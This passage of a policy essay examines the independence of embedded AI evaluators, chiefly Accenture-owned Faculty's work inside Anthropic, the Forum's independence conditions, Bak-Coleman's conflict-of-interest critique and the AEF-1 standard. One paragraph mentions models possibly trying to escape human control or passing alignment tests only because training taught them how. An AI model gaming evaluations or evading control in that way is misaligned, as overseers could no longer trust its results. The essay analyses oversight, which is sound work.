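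The letter also says that developers should not own or govern their evaluators, and that payment should not depend on what the evaluators find. The deal may meet these parts of the independence condition, because nobody has reported that Anthropic controls Accenture or pays it according to its findings.

The Forum wants evaluators to have the systems, data and tools that a developer gives to the senior staff who carry out its own risk assessments. This condition is stricter than asking for the access any employee has, since a new employee in the sales department, for example, would not normally see training records.

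Rules for company auditors follow similar reasoning to the ban on other business. Britain and the United States restrict the consulting work an auditor may sell to a company whose accounts it audits, because the auditor might overlook problems in the accounts to protect its consulting fees. If the Forum's condition had applied to OpenAI in 2024, Faculty could not have held an embedded role there, because it was reselling OpenAI's models.

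The ban would also suit some of the people who proposed it, because specialist non-profits would find it easier to comply with than consultancies would. Employees of METR and SecureBio signed the letter in a personal capacity, as did the head of SaferAI, the non-profit that the institute hired to review its own methods. Their interest in the outcome doesn't make the ban wrong.

### Objections to the Forum's own independence

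Critics had already attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good, and its donors have funded a good deal of research on the dangers of AI.

Bak-Coleman (2026) makes the most detailed criticism of the Forum in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that set up supposedly independent evaluators, and that staff move freely between all three. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for a philanthropic organisation linked to effective altruism before co-founding Guidelight, a member of the Forum.

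Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and their investors' charities funded the inspectors. He also uses METR's own test for a conflict of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

He shows that the connections exist but does not identify an evaluation that they changed. The same is true of the evidence about Faculty and OpenAI. The financial link he describes is also less direct than Accenture's. A donor's shares in a developer might influence a charity, which might influence an evaluator, whereas Accenture earns money whenever it sells a service built on Claude.

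The number of evaluators his argument covers is more troubling. Hiring several of them gives less protection if they share donors, former employers and assumptions, because they may all overlook the same thing. On that view, Accenture could be a useful addition, since it doesn't obviously need those charities' money. Faculty would have a different conflict of interest, and its mistakes might at least differ from METR's.

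People involved with the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations, which the letter also cites. This is the only reply he reports. He answered on 3 December with Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, which lists what he sees as loopholes in the standard:

- AEF-1 asks whether staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. The question misses people who have just left such a job or are discussing one. METR answered no for an assessment of Anthropic in November, although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job.
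- The standard rules out control by the developer under evaluation but does not expressly rule out control by a competitor. OpenAI has named Goodfire, an AI company in which Anthropic invested in 2025, as an embedded assessor. Goodfire would have to disclose any stake that Anthropic still holds, but the rule on control would not by itself prevent the arrangement.
- An evaluator may write a gentler report for fear of losing access next time, and AEF-1 does not remove that pressure.

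The first example is less damaging to METR than it sounds. Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR seems to have told readers about the job talks even though the form did not require it. His point about the form is still valid, since a less scrupulous evaluator could give the same answer and disclose nothing more.

A longer look-back period would deal with much of the employment problem. Bak-Coleman notes that the journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Under that rule, Faculty would have had to declare its 2024 testing for OpenAI when it began work for Anthropic. Its known contracts with the institute would also fall within the period.

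The provisions he quotes would not necessarily disqualify Accenture. They forbid the developer from controlling the evaluator and require the evaluator to disclose conflicts, and Accenture could meet both requirements while still selling Claude. The letter's ban on other significant business is the stronger protection here.

### Why access may not be enough

An independent evaluator with excellent access to a model might still be unable to tell whether it is safe. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results of outside evaluation useful. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face about evaluation at the time.

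Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that discussion of auditing is ahead of the science, because developers make few standardised claims about risk that an auditor could show to be true or false. Researchers also lack settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on alignment tests only because training taught it how to pass them.

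Embedded evaluators could therefore be much better at some tasks than others. Faculty could check whether Anthropic ran a promised test by looking at records and asking staff. It would have more trouble deciding whether a good result meant that the model was trustworthy, because two competent evaluators might interpret the same evidence differently.

This makes Accenture's conflict of interest more important, because an evaluator with a small preference for good news can favour a client more easily, and with less risk of detection, when a result depends on judgement than when a test has a clear answer. The Forum wants evaluators to release their evidence as well as their conclusions, partly so that others can form their own view.

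### Payment by a government or by the developer

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is weak on authority, because a bank supervisor works for the state and the bank cannot remove them. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and nothing in the announced terms suggests that Faculty is in a stronger position.

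Faculty's position was different when the institute paid it. The institute chose the work, received the findings and could have its own researchers check them. The institute had no AI model to sell, so a report of serious weaknesses would not have driven away customers. Faculty still had a reason to protect OpenAI, but it was not asking OpenAI to pay for the report.

Government funding has weaknesses too. The institute relies on developers' goodwill and has never published Faculty's findings. Ministers who want AI companies to invest in Britain may also want to avoid public disputes with them, and a contractor that depended on government work could come to share that preference.

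If Faculty found a serious fault in a model two months before its release while working inside Anthropic, it could tell the engineers while the fault was still easy to fix. It might not have seen the model that early if it were working for the institute. But if the engineers disagreed and wanted to go ahead, Faculty would have to argue against the company paying it, whereas a contractor paid by the institute could report the fault to a client with no stake in the release date.

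Developer-funded evaluation is therefore better suited to finding and fixing faults early than to reassuring people who do not already trust the developer. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. For Faculty, the answer depends largely on contract terms that the two companies have not yet explained.

Anthropic could reduce the pressure without waiting for a pooled fund. It could pay several years' fees in advance to a trustee, or give up the right to end the contract because of a finding. It could also let Faculty send its full reports to the institute, which already handles developers' secrets. None of these steps would stop Accenture from selling Claude, so the Forum's main objection would remain.

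### Faculty and the institute since the sale

Faculty probably no longer works for the institute. Its last known order would have ended by about mid-2025, and Accenture is not among the institute's known suppliers of evaluations. Faculty could still be working as a subcontractor, since the institute does not always publish subcontractors' names.

Neither the institute nor Faculty is known to have commented publicly on the overlap between Faculty's work for the institute and its work for Anthropic. The overlap continued after the contracts ended, because the institute tests Anthropic's models and Faculty's staff helped with the threat models that guide such tests. Those staff still have a duty of confidence, but they retain the knowledge they gained.

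The reuse clause in the December 2024 order could also affect Faculty's work for Anthropic. If Faculty asked to use material from the order in that work, officials could allow general software but refuse any test questions.

Faculty would have a more direct conflict of interest if the institute gave it a new contract to examine Claude. It would be reporting to the government on a model that its owner, Accenture, sells, while Anthropic, the model's developer, paid it for similar work. Officials could avoid this by limiting the contract to other developers' models.
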